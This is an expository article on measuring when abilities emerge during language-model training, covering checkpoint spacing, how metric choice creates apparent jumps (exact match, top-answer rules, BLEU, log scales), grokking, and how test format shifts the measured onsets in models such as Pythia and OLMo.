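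Xu describes the checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens as adjacent published ones. However, the Allen Institute for AI's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) listed checkpoints for every 1,000 steps as "coming soon", which would put 69 checkpoints inside the gap. At least one was available by 2025, because Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested the same model at 209 billion tokens in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. Measuring the share of sinks at that checkpoint would narrow the range of possible curves. Xu acknowledges that the transition could look sharper or smoother with a different set of checkpoints.

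Xu also concludes that architecture affects the shape of the curve, reasoning that OLMo and OLMoE were trained on the same dataset, DCLM. But the model card lists a different dataset, Dolma, for OLMo. The two models may therefore differ in data as well as architecture, and the shapes themselves are uncertain.

### Separate events that look simultaneous

If two abilities both appear between the same two checkpoints, either one may have come first, and their onsets may be almost the whole gap apart. In Xu's Pythia results, the heads that copy repeated sequences and the first sizeable group of attention sinks both show up at step 3,000, and the previous checkpoint tested was step 512. Xu treats this as a limit of the checkpoint spacing, not as evidence of a single transition, and says finer checkpoints would be needed. Pythia's published checkpoints include two in that gap, at steps 1,000 and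 2,000.

Chen and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results. They trained BERT, a model that learns to fill in masked words, and tested how well it did this from passages of different lengths. Its predictions improved abruptly at every length, apparently at the same time. In a version they trained with a penalty on attention between grammatically related words, the improvements came one after another, starting with the longest passages. The researchers point out that the ordinary model's improvements may have seemed simultaneous only because they came later in training, when the researchers were saving checkpoints less often.

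The researchers faced the same limit with MultiBERTs, a published set of 25 BERT runs, five of which have intermediate checkpoints. In their own runs, specialised attention to grammatically related words appeared before an abrupt improvement on grammar tests. In MultiBERTs, both changes seem to happen within the first 20,000 steps, and the checkpoints are too far apart to time them. The five runs are therefore consistent with either order.

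### How thinning the observations creates steps

The developmental psychologists Adolph, Robinson and colleagues tested the effect of sparse observations in *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?* (2008). They took daily records of 32 infant motor skills over the first 18 months of life, removed observations to simulate visits every 2 to 31 days, and interpolated across the gaps. In the daily records, many skills came and went before they became reliable. With fewer observations, these variable trajectories looked like single steps, and the estimated ages of onset became less accurate. Sensitivity to the daily variation fell as an inverse power of the interval between observations, and the loss was severe once the interval exceeded seven days. *How the Speechome Recorder Can Change Our Understanding of Developmental Trajectories* (Chin, Vosoughi and colleagues) notes that sensitivity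 already dropped sharply when observations went from daily to every two or three days.

Widely spaced checkpoints can hide a period when a model passes a test only some of the time, making the ability look as if it arrived all at once. Suppose the model's chance of passing rises from 5% to 95% over ten successive checkpoints, in steps of 10 percentage points. Before these ten it always fails, and afterwards it always passes. If the results are independent, a researcher who tests every checkpoint has only an 18% chance of seeing a single switch from failure to success, with no failures after the first pass. A researcher who tests every fifth checkpoint sees a single switch about 96% of the time.

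Anyone with a dense set of checkpoints can repeat Adolph and colleagues' experiment. If a curve looks gradual with all the checkpoints but abrupt with every second one, the wider spacing is too coarse to support a claim of abruptness. A curve that looks abrupt in both cases may still turn out to be gradual when checkpoints are spaced more closely.

### Narrowing the interval

The most efficient way to narrow a date is to test a few widely spaced checkpoints, find the gap in which the score changes, and then test more checkpoints inside it. This needs no new training if the trainer has saved enough checkpoints. Binary search quickly finds where the score crosses a given level. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, it would take at most seven tests to find, to within 1,000 steps, when the share of sink heads in OLMo 1B crosses 50%. To bound the transition width, a researcher would search for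 the 10% and 90% levels instead.

The search assumes that a capability is never lost once it emerges, which Baherwani and colleagues confirmed for their tasks. The assumption is plausible for attention sinks too, since Xu found that no head that became a sink later stopped being one in any of the three models. It would be riskier for individual copying heads, some of which stopped copying later in training.

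A noisy test can also send the search the wrong way. On the 200-question test described earlier, a guessing model reaches 30% about 6.2% of the time. If a search tests seven checkpoints from before the true onset, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − (1 − 0.062)⁷, or about 36%. An error at the first test can move the date by up to half the run, and the search won't return to correct it. Researchers should finish by testing several checkpoints on both sides of the estimated date, including some far from it.

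When no checkpoints exist inside the gap, the trainer has to produce them. Saving every step is usually impractical. At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a 7-billion-weight model takes up about 14 gigabytes, so all 1.4 million steps of OLMo 3's main run would need about 20 petabytes. The trainer can instead resume from the last checkpoint before the change and save often until the change is over. To continue the run accurately, the training program has to restore the weights, the running averages that the optimiser keeps for each weight, the position in the data and the point in the learning-rate schedule.

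AI2 did something similar for OLMo 2. According to AI2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, it retrained the 1-billion-weight model from step 0 after the original run, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The 37 checkpoints end at step 36,000, or about 76 billion tokens, so the rerun took only about 2% of the steps in the full run. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used these checkpoints to date onsets. The same study applied its main new measure to the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model at only five checkpoints, about 1.5 trillion tokens apart. Those five can show whether a pattern also occurs in a larger model, but they give very little information about when it began.

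AI2 warns that the early checkpoints from its rerun differ from the original run, even though both start from the same weights, because large-scale training isn't fully deterministic. Tiny differences in rounding can grow over thousands of steps. A date measured on the rerun therefore may not match the original. Both sets include checkpoints at steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000. A researcher can compare scores at the last three to see whether the runs developed in the same way. If they didn't, the date should be treated as approximate for the original.

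The published date should include whatever interval remains. "Between 117 and 264 billion tokens" is more informative than "264 billion", which is only the first checkpoint at which the change was seen. A midpoint, such as the one Baherwani and colleagues use, is convenient for plotting but can be wrong by as much as half the interval. If seven of ten runs with different seeds acquire an ability and three don't, the average date of the seven is too early for the whole group because it leaves out the slowest runs. The median of all ten still lies within the observed range.

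Intervals also show which comparisons between dates are reliable. Xu reports that OLMo 1B's copying circuit had formed at 23 billion tokens and that half of the model's heads had become attention sinks at 264 billion, 11.5 times as late. The preceding tested checkpoints were at 10 and 117 billion, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 5 to 26. The order is reliable because the two intervals don't overlap, but the factor of 11.5 depends on which checkpoints were tested.

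## Choose a metric that does not create the jump

Closer checkpoints can't correct a distortion caused by the scoring rule. One common rule, exact match, gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If the answer has *L* tokens, and the model gives each right token a probability of *p* once the earlier ones are right, a sampled answer has a *p*^*L* chance of being entirely right. For ten tokens, that chance is 0.1% when *p* is 50%, 35% at 90% and 60% at 95%. Most of the improvement in *p* therefore happens while the score is close to zero.

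Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the sudden abilities reported in larger models arise in this way. They assumed that the loss per token falls smoothly as a power of the number of weights *N*, which gives

*p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^*α*), with *α* negative, and exact match ≈ *p*^*L*.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" compares exact match with token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct the answer. If the correct answer has *L* tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, exact match accuracy is roughly *p*^*L*, while edit distance is roughly *L*(1 − *p*) and so falls linearly as *p* rises. Both formulas treat all tokens as equally hard and independent, which the paper acknowledges is false for real answers.

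### The evidence from model size

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the answers had four or five digits, accuracy stayed near zero in the smaller models and then rose sharply. When they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the improvement was gradual. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models were right more often than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as *p*^*L* predicts.

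"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks. Sudden abilities appeared under at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics. In a hand-labelled list of such abilities, more than 92% appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice rule that gives credit when the right option has the highest probability. The paper also produces jumps on purpose in image models. The reconstruction error of one family of networks fell smoothly with size, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose suddenly.

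The image experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that a metric created any particular jump in a language model. Berti and colleagues also doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic ability. If the right sum is 9724, an answer of 2724 is one digit off by edit distance but wrong by 7,000. They also point out that the plots with extra test questions use a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. The largest GPT-3 model is 26 times the size of the next largest, so these four models can't show how abrupt the last improvement was.

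All of this evidence compares models of different sizes. The arithmetic of *p*^*L* also applies to successive checkpoints, because it doesn't depend on why *p* changed. But *p* can't be assumed to change smoothly during training, since Baherwani and colleagues found in Pythia that the probability of a particular answer can rise abruptly within a run.

### What exact match does to a date

Suppose *p* rises logistically during training, with its midpoint at 100 billion tokens and a scale *s* of 10 billion:

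*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*t* − 100)/10)).

The table shows when exact match reaches 50% for answers of different lengths, and how wide the transition is.

| Tokens in the answer | Exact match reaches 50% (billion tokens) | Transition width (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 44 |
| 2 | 109 | 37 |
| 5 | 119 | 33 |
| 10 | 126 | 32 |
| 100 | 150 | 31 |

For a ten-token answer, the delay is about 2.6*s*, and the width shrinks from 4.4*s* to 3.2*s*. The width never falls below about 3.1*s*, however long the answer is. In this model, exact match mostly delays the onset and makes the rise only slightly steeper.

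The formula of Schaeffer and colleagues gives an even stronger version of this result. Raising exp(−(*N*/*c*)^*α*) to the power *L* is the same as multiplying *c* by *L*^(1/|*α*|), which moves the curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape. If *α* is −0.5, a model needs to be 100 times as large to reach the same score on ten tokens as on one. The ten-token curve looks more abrupt because a plot with a limited range shows its flat lower part and steep middle, but only the upper part of the single-token curve.

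Because of this delay, if a model learns two skills at the same time and rate, but one test requires a single token and the other requires ten, the second skill will seem to emerge 26 billion tokens later. The flat stretch before the rise is also misleading, because exact match over ten tokens stays below 1% until about 105 billion tokens, when *p* has already reached 63%.

The decoding method also affects the measured date. The formula *p*^*L* applies when the model samples each token according to its probabilities, but many evaluations use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. A token with more than half the probability must rank first, so the greedy answer in this example is correct by 100 billion training tokens at the latest. Sampled answers don't reach 50% accuracy until 126 billion. Two researchers could therefore get dates 26 billion tokens apart even if they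 used the same checkpoints, questions and exact-match rule.

### A top-answer rule turns a gradual rise into a step

Greedy decoding and most multiple-choice tests give credit when the right answer ranks first. On a single question, any smooth rise past the competing answers therefore becomes an instantaneous step in the score. Suppose a question has two options, and the probability of the right one climbs in a straight line from 40% to 60% over 50 billion tokens. The score is 0 for the first 25 billion tokens and 1 for the rest. The probability has a transition width of 40 billion tokens, while the score has a width of zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the general form of this example, in which an underlying score grows with the logarithm of scale and the metric records only whether that score has passed a cutoff.

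Averaging over many questions smooths the step only if the questions have different crossing points. If they are equally hard, they all step together and accuracy on the whole test jumps. If the crossing points follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 billion tokens, accuracy takes about 26 billion tokens to go from 10% to 90%, however quickly the probability on each question changes. The width of an accuracy curve can therefore depend more on how varied the questions are than on how fast the model learned. Learning is likely to look sudden on a grammar test built from one sentence template and gradual on an exam covering many subjects.

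### Delayed generalisation in a linear model

The same artifact can produce a long delay between the rise in training accuracy and the rise in test accuracy. Researchers call this delay grokking and often attribute it to a switch from memorising to understanding. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) reproduced the delay in a mathematically solvable model that has no such switch.

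Their network only multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. It learns to copy another network of the same kind, whose weights are fixed. The loss ℒ is the average squared error, and an output counts as correct if its squared error is below a threshold *ε*. Because the errors follow a normal distribution,

accuracy = erf(√(*ε* / 2ℒ)),

where erf is the error function, which here gives the share of errors small enough to count as correct. Accuracy is 8% when the loss is 100*ε*, 68% when it equals *ε* and 95% when it is *ε*/4. The loss falls smoothly through all these values, and nothing in the network changes as it passes them.

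The delay arises because the loss on unseen examples is higher than the training loss and so reaches *ε*/4 later. Let *λ* be the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples, and *η*₀ the learning rate. When *λ* is below 1, both losses eventually fall exponentially at the same rate, with the loss on unseen examples larger by a factor of 1/(1 − √*λ*)². For a very strict threshold, the time between the two accuracies reaching 95% is then

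Δ*t* ≈ ln(1 / (1 − √*λ*)) / (2*η*₀(1 − √*λ*)²).

With a learning rate of 0.01, the gap is about 40 steps when *λ* is 0.1 and about 56,000 steps when *λ* is 0.9. This formula doesn't include the threshold *ε* because the formula holds only in the limit as *ε* goes to zero. At ordinary thresholds, the gap depends heavily on *ε*. The next table shows solutions to the paper's late-training loss formulas for *λ* = 0.9 and the same learning rate.

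| Threshold *ε* | Training accuracy reaches 95% (step) | Accuracy on unseen examples reaches 95% (step) | Gap (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 590 | 10,000 | 9,400 |
| 0.001 | 2,400 | 22,900 | 20,500 |
| 0.0001 | 7,700 | 38,600 | 30,900 |

The loss curves are identical in all three rows, yet the stricter definition of "correct" more than triples the delay. The loss has to fall about 170-fold for accuracy to climb from 10% to 90%, so the accuracy curve is not a true step either.

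Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this setting is an artifact of how accuracy is defined. They note that accuracy is an exact function of the loss only because the model is so simple, though their equations also describe a small two-layer nonlinear network quite well. The result shows that a late rise in accuracy isn't enough evidence that what a network is doing has changed. Transformers may still undergo such a change, and researchers can look for it in the loss or in their internal workings.

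### Measuring very small success rates

Keeping the same definition of success but measuring it more finely can reveal progress before the visible rise. A model that solves each problem once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly score zero on 200 questions with one attempt each. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil for such cases. The model keeps generating answers to a question until *r* of them are correct. If this takes *K* answers, the score is *r*/*K*. The researchers set *r* to 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 answers if the model hadn't succeeded.

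In the ten-token example, the success rate reaches 1 in 100,000 at about 92 billion tokens, when *p* is 32%. PassUntil could begin to detect progress at that point, whereas exact match doesn't reach 1% until 105 billion tokens. This takes a lot of computation, because 200 questions that each reach the limit of 100,000 answers require 20 million answers per checkpoint. The score *r*/*K* also overestimates small rates on average. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the mean score over many questions will be about nine times the true rate with *r* = 1 and twice the true rate with *r* = 2. Using (*r* − 1)/(*K* − 1) instead removes this bias when *r* is at least 2.

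Hu and colleagues used the method to predict the performance of a model with 2.4 billion weights from models with 30 million to 1.5 billion. On a set of programming problems, they predicted a success rate of 5.987%, and the actual rate was 5.990%. Their prediction was less accurate for guessing films from emoji, a task that others had cited as a sudden ability. They predicted 0.31%, and the actual rate was 0.26%. But the small models were measurably improving on this task even when their scores were so low that an ordinary test would have recorded them as zero.

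One objection to replacing exact match with a smoother metric is that this doesn't explain why the score people care about rises suddenly. PassUntil avoids that objection, but it doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where a model can get a quarter of the answers right by guessing, and lucky guesses hide small improvements.

Some acceleration remained even at this resolution. If the loss on every token follows the same power law, log(−log(success rate)) plotted against log(model size) is a straight line. In five of eight tasks that required the model to pick up unusual patterns from examples, the curve bent towards faster improvement. Hu and colleagues proved that requiring several steps, each improving at its own power-law rate, bends the curve the other way, so under their assumptions multi-step answers can't explain the acceleration. But each task had only 20 test questions, and these results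 again concern model size.

### A tipping point under continuous scores

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) is the most relevant reply to Schaeffer and colleagues for dating a capability within a training run. Du's team trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start of training. The other four were MMLU (exam questions with four options), a Chinese counterpart called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems. On these, all three models performed no better than chance until their pretraining loss had fallen to about 2.2.

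The researchers then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the right option and the Brier score. The Brier score is the sum over all options of the squared difference between the model's probability and the correct value (1 for the right option and 0 for the others). The turning point remained under both metrics.

This is good evidence that the late start on these two benchmarks isn't due only to a top-answer rule. It isn't evidence of a jump, because the scores climbed gradually after the turning point. The horizontal axis was loss rather than tokens, so the same turning point falls on a different date in each model. The flat stretch may also hide some progress, because the standard error of chance-level accuracy is about 0.4 percentage points with MMLU's 14,042 questions and about 1.2 with C-Eval's 1,346. Both tests also require the separate skill of handling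 the multiple-choice format.

### How a continuous score can mislead

A score that rises smoothly may be measuring something other than the ability in question. Early in training, a model may learn what kind of word belongs in the answer without learning which word is right. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 0.1% to 10% while that of a wrong answer rises from 0.4% to 40%. The right answer has become a hundred times more probable, but the wrong answer is still four times as probable as the right one. Du and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work on BIG-Bench, which found that the probability of correct options improved smoothly. The probabilities of incorrect options had also risen in that work, and the two separated only near the end of training.

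The Brier score has a similar problem. On four-option questions where each option is right equally often, a model that always chooses A with full confidence averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% gets 0.75. Lower is better, so a model can halve its score by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. Schaeffer and colleagues reported that jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues reply that, after allowing for how the scores seem to have been scaled, only the largest model beat uniform guessing. If so, the smooth part of the curve shows smaller models becoming less confident in their wrong answers.

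A metric that gives partial credit can still create a jump. Berti and colleagues cite a jump in French-to-English translation as evidence of emergence under a continuous metric, BLEU. BLEU multiplies the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match a reference translation, then takes the fourth root. A translation with no matching four-word sequence can therefore score zero even if most of its words are right. Simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues show BLEU falling sharply after a slight increase in the error rate, so a jump in BLEU isn't enough to show that the ability itself emerged suddenly.

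For questions with fixed options, a better continuous score is the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct option minus that of the most probable incorrect option. The margin stays constant if both options become more probable by the same factor, and it crosses zero exactly when the correct option becomes the most probable. Tracking it shows how long the model took to approach that point, which the top-answer score does not show.

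### No scale is neutral

Even for a single probability, the apparent size of a change depends on the scale. The most common scales are the probability itself, its natural logarithm, and the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

| Change in *p* | Rise in probability (percentage points) | Rise in log-probability | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% to 0.1% | 0.1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 45% to 55% | 10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
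| 99% to 99.9% | 0.9 | 0.01 | 2.3 |

If each of these changes took the same amount of training, the second would be the fastest in probability, and the first would be the fastest in both log-probability and log-odds. The third would be much faster than the second in log-odds but much slower in log-probability.

The choice of scale changes how abrupt the logistic curve used earlier looks. In probability, it is an S-curve that rises mainly around 100 billion tokens. In log-odds, it is a straight line with no jump. In log-probability, it rises steadily at first and levels off at around 100 billion tokens, so the ability seems nearly complete just where the probability is rising fastest.

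A rule based on half the total rise also gives different dates for different metrics. Over a run of 200 billion tokens, the halfway point is at 100 billion in probability and log-odds, but at 50 billion in log-probability. If training continues to 300 billion, the log-odds date moves to 150 billion and the other two stay the same.

On a single question, a fixed threshold gives the same date on all three scales, because a probability of 50% is the same event as log-odds of zero or a log-probability of −0.69. The dates can differ when researchers average over questions before applying the threshold, because the average of the logarithms isn't the logarithm of the average. An instantaneous change in the probability would be a jump on all three scales, but a fast, continuous change can look abrupt on one and gradual on another. Most claims of abruptness concern changes of this second kind.

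The choice of scale should therefore depend on what the date will be used for. Probability suits questions about how often a sampled answer will be right. Log-probability corresponds to the loss that training reduces, so it suits questions about when the model began to learn. Log-odds make changes near 0% and near 100% equally visible. Anyone who reports an abrupt change should state both the scale and the clock used to measure training.

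### The dispute by 2026

Later work suggests that not all jumps come from the metric. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that largely succeeded and a group that largely failed. To check whether exact match had caused the split, the researchers took the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaged it over the problems. This measure is continuous but, like exact match, it gives an answer a bad score if even one token is bad. The runs still split into two groups when scored this way.

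They found a similar split in a language model with half a billion weights. They made 80 copies, replaced part of each with random weights, and trained them further on a mixture containing 10% MMLU questions. The results formed two groups even when measured by loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that there was only one (*p* < 0.001). In one group, accuracy was near 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because those models didn't give answers in the required form. The experiment therefore partly measures whether models follow the answer format.

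Zhao and colleagues conclude that each run either learns such a skill or doesn't, and that the chance of learning it changes gradually with model size. This differs both from the view that an ability appears at a fixed size and from the view that better metrics make the jump disappear. But they compared finished runs, so their results don't show how quickly any one run moved from failure to success.

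Berti and colleagues describe other results on each side. Gu and colleagues (2025) found sharp transitions in how well models memorised facts as model size and the proportion of fact-rich data changed, and the transitions remained when performance was measured by loss. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed benchmark scores from several thousand models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But those models differ in data and training methods, so sharp transitions at different model sizes could blend into a gradual trend. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that researchers cannot determine from a performance curve whether an ability is emergent, and need to identify an internal mechanism that explains it.

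These positions are compatible if they concern different abilities or different meanings of emergence. A metric can create a jump, but some sharp changes still appear with a continuous score, so researchers have to check each reported jump separately.

### Checking whether the metric created a jump

Published scores are not enough for the check. At each checkpoint, researchers should save the log-probability of every token in the right answer and, for multiple-choice questions, of every option. They can then compute any of these metrics without running the model again.

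When answers are sampled and scored by exact match, the expected score is the product of the reference answer's token probabilities, averaged over all questions. If this matches the observed score and the token probabilities rise gradually across the checkpoints where the score jumps, the metric created the jump. If the token probabilities jump at the same checkpoints, the metric didn't create it. If the expected and observed scores differ, the model may be giving correct answers in a different wording, which the calculation doesn't count.

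The per-token probabilities have to be multiplied within each question before the results are averaged across questions. Suppose *p* is 99% per token for half of the questions and 50% for the other half. The average *p* of 74.5% would predict an exact-match score of 5% over ten tokens, but the actual score would be 45%, because the model gets most of the easy questions right. Applying the formula to the average would therefore greatly overstate how much the metric lowers the score.

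For a top-answer score, researchers can plot the margin for each question and mark where it crosses zero. If the margins climb steadily and many cross zero between the same two checkpoints, accuracy jumps because equally hard questions pass the cutoff together. If the margins stay flat and then rise steeply between those checkpoints, the top-answer rule did not cause the jump.

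## Check whether the date belongs to the capability or to the way it was asked for

Even with a good metric and closely spaced checkpoints, a researcher can date when a model learned a test's format instead of when it gained the capability, because every test requires both. A model may have learned that Paris is the capital of France and still fail a multiple-choice question about it because it can't yet answer with the number of an option. The researcher would then date the same fact earlier with a sentence-completion test than with a multiple-choice one.

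### Six onsets for the same facts

Elhelo and colleagues measured how far apart such onsets can be. They chose 230 facts, 46 each about capitals, official languages, landmark locations, company headquarters and musicians' instruments. They tested each fact in six formats, with ten wordings per format, on 105 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. A hundred of these came from main pretraining, spaced about 14,000 steps (59 billion tokens) apart. The other five were the last checkpoint of midtraining, the last checkpoint of the long-document phase, and three post-trained models.

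The 0.6 threshold applies to (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *p* is the probability of the answer's first token, averaged over the wordings, and *c* is the probability expected from guessing. The onset of a format was the first checkpoint at which at least 25% of the facts reached this threshold in that format.

| Format | Onset (steps) | Tokens | Unadjusted probability required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a plain sentence | 70,000 | 290 billion | 60% |
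| Filling in a blank | 70,000 | 290 billion | 60% |
| Open question | 85,000 | 360 billion | 60% |
| Multiple choice, four options | 99,000 | 420 billion | 70% |
| Negated multiple choice, two options | 868,000 | 3.6 trillion | 80% |
| Judging a statement true or false | Long-document phase | 6.03–6.08 trillion | 80% |

These step counts apply only to the 7-billion-weight model, not to the 32-billion-weight version that the researchers also tested.

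The dates for open questions and ordinary multiple choice are one checkpoint apart, so the true onsets could be almost simultaneous. The gap between ordinary and negated multiple choice is 769,000 steps, far more than checkpoint spacing can explain. In a negated question, the model must choose which of two cities is *not* the capital of France. A model that can pick Paris out of four cities has the knowledge to reject it here, so the delay probably reflects difficulty with the word "not". Accuracy well below 50% would be good evidence for this, because it would mean the model identifies Paris as the capital and wrongly chooses it.

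The threshold may also contribute to the late dates, since the two-option formats require a higher probability. Suppose a model tends to answer "true", giving the right answer 95% probability on true statements but only 55% on false ones. Its average of 75% falls short of the required 80%. A stricter threshold affects sentence completion most. When Elhelo and colleagues raised the adjusted threshold to 0.8, this format, one of the two earliest, never reached an onset, probably because "The capital city of France is" has other good continuations, such as "located", which take probability away from "Paris".

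The true/false date is hard to interpret because the researchers tested only the final checkpoints of midtraining and the long-document phase. A follow-up could narrow the date by testing more checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* used twelve from midtraining and at least eight from the long-document phase. Even with a narrower date, either the data or the learning rate could have caused the improvement, since both changed late in training.

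### Hidden knowledge or separate abilities

Elhelo and colleagues then asked whether a fact learned in one format becomes available in the others. If all formats draw on the same stored fact, then

onset of the fact in format *t* ≤ max(its earliest onset in any other format, onset of format *t*).

For example, if the model first names the capital of Peru in answer to an open question at step 200,000, it should also pass the multiple-choice version by then, because that format's onset was step 99,000. The 47.9% failure rate given earlier comes from 1,031 such predictions. The researchers excluded 175 failures in which the model had since lost the fact in the other formats or could no longer handle the format being tested. Including them would raise the failure rate to about 55%. On the other hand, the researchers counted a fact as a failure even if it arrived only one checkpoint late.

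One interpretation is that the model has a single ability that doesn't show in some formats. Elhelo and colleagues favour another, in which the model learns to retrieve the same fact separately for different formats. We can't tell from the failure rate which is right, because a single store of facts can also produce many failures. Suppose a model has 100 facts, and fact number *k* becomes strong enough for sentence completion at *k* billion tokens. Multiple choice needs a stronger memory, which each fact reaches 20 billion tokens later. The model knows 25% of the facts in multiple choice at 45 billion tokens, which is the onset of that format. The first 25 facts are on time, but the other 75 are late, so 75% of the predictions fail.

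The formats differed in more than overall difficulty, though, because some facts were unusually easy or hard in a particular format. The researchers measured this by splitting the variation in log-probability into a part due to the fact, a part due to the format and a part due to the interaction between them. The interaction was statistically significant at every checkpoint and accounted for 10% of the variation at the end of main pretraining and 23% in the final model.

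This counts against a purely shared ability, but format alone accounted for 60% of the variation at the end of main pretraining. The general difficulty of the format therefore mattered much more than particular pairings of fact and format during most of the period when the onsets occurred. Some of the interaction could also come from the percentage scale, because facts can hardly differ in an easy format once it is close to 100%, while they still differ in a hard one.

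Some of the results suggest that a test format can hide what a model knows. When the model became able to judge statements true or false, 65.3% of the facts tested in that format were available on time, so it had evidently learned many of them earlier. Facts known from sentence completion also appeared on time in each of the other formats 62–94% of the time. For facts known from either kind of multiple choice, excluding the late true/false format, the range was 3–42%. This lower range could mean that the model stores facts separately for different formats, or simply that recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing it.

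The best evidence for separate abilities comes from the internal components of fully trained OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 models. The researchers searched for small sets of components that supported one fact in one format. In one experiment on official languages, switching off such a set reduced accuracy on that fact in that format by 29–89%, while accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. We would expect accuracy to fall in every format if the formats relied on a single shared store, and to fall for every fact if the components only handled the format.

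However, the search penalised sets of components that affected anything else, so it shows that separable components exist, but not that they hold everything the model uses to recall the fact. The experiments also covered only facts that these models already knew in all the formats, so they don't show how the facts developed during training. The models lost less accuracy when they reasoned in writing before answering. In one experiment with Gemma 2, the loss was 12–30%, compared with 20–72% for direct answers. A model that can't retrieve a fact directly in one format may still be able to retrieve it another way.

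### Test the format on its own

A researcher can separately date when a model learns the multiple-choice format by testing it on questions that require almost no knowledge. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) did this with a synthetic task about colours. An earlier 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo 0724, learned the format between steps 80,000 and 100,000. If its score on a multiple-choice exam also rises in that interval, the gain may come from learning the format rather than from new knowledge. The scoring rule still affects the date, because the model ranked the options accurately at 100,000 and 200,000 steps but gave the right one a high probability only after much more training.

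Another check is to remove the options from the prompt and use a cloze test, in which the researcher computes the probability the model assigns to the text of each possible answer and counts the most probable one as its choice. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared both formats in 56 models without chat or instruction tuning. On two tests of science and common sense, models trained after November 2023 did no better in cloze form than older models trained with the same amount of computation. When the questions listed the options, the newer models led by 11 to 12 percentage points. They had mostly become better at multiple choice, perhaps because developers had begun to add instructions and question-answer text to pretraining data. If a trainer adds such text partway through a run, multiple-choice scores can jump without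 a matching gain in knowledge.

### Give every checkpoint the same preparation

The most thorough remedy is to give every checkpoint the same short fine-tuning on the task before testing it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this with their 56 models. Before fine-tuning, newer models outscored older ones trained with the same amount of computation by 7 percentage points on the exam benchmark MMLU and by 19 on math word problems. After fine-tuning, both gaps were about half a point and no longer statistically significant.

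Fine-tuning also changed the point at which the older models began to beat chance on MMLU:

| Fine-tuning examples | Pretraining computation at onset (operations) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |

The onset moved by a factor of 23 even though the questions and the accuracy metric stayed the same. Without fine-tuning, the rise was still sharp under the Brier score, so the format was hiding ability that a continuous metric didn't reveal. However, these were separate models of different sizes, not checkpoints from one run.

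Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, applied the remedy to checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights. They plotted scores against pretraining loss *L* and fitted

score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*,

where *B* is the initial flat level, *A* the slope of the later rise and *E* the loss at which the rise begins. Fine-tuning moved *E* to higher losses, which occur earlier in training, and more examples moved it further. On a test of grammatical judgement, fine-tuning on all the available examples moved the onset to before the earliest checkpoint, so the researchers could no longer date it.

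Putting examples in the prompt takes less compute than fine-tuning, but it may not have the same effect. Snell and colleagues found that using five examples instead of none did not meaningfully change the onset on MMLU. Training a short prefix to the prompt, with the model's weights unchanged, did not meaningfully change it either, although it improved scores after the onset. A model that still fails with a few examples in its prompt may therefore pass after fine-tuning.

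Fine-tuning a model before testing it can also change which checkpoint looks best. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on training a 30-billion-weight model, compared 23 checkpoints before and after fine-tuning each on the same 6.3-billion-token dataset. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.80 among 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.44 among 10 later ones. From step 159,000 to step 210,000, the average score before fine-tuning fell from 61.41 to 60.76, while the average after fine-tuning rose from 66.22 to 66.83. Someone looking only at the scores before fine-tuning would have concluded that the model had stopped improving.

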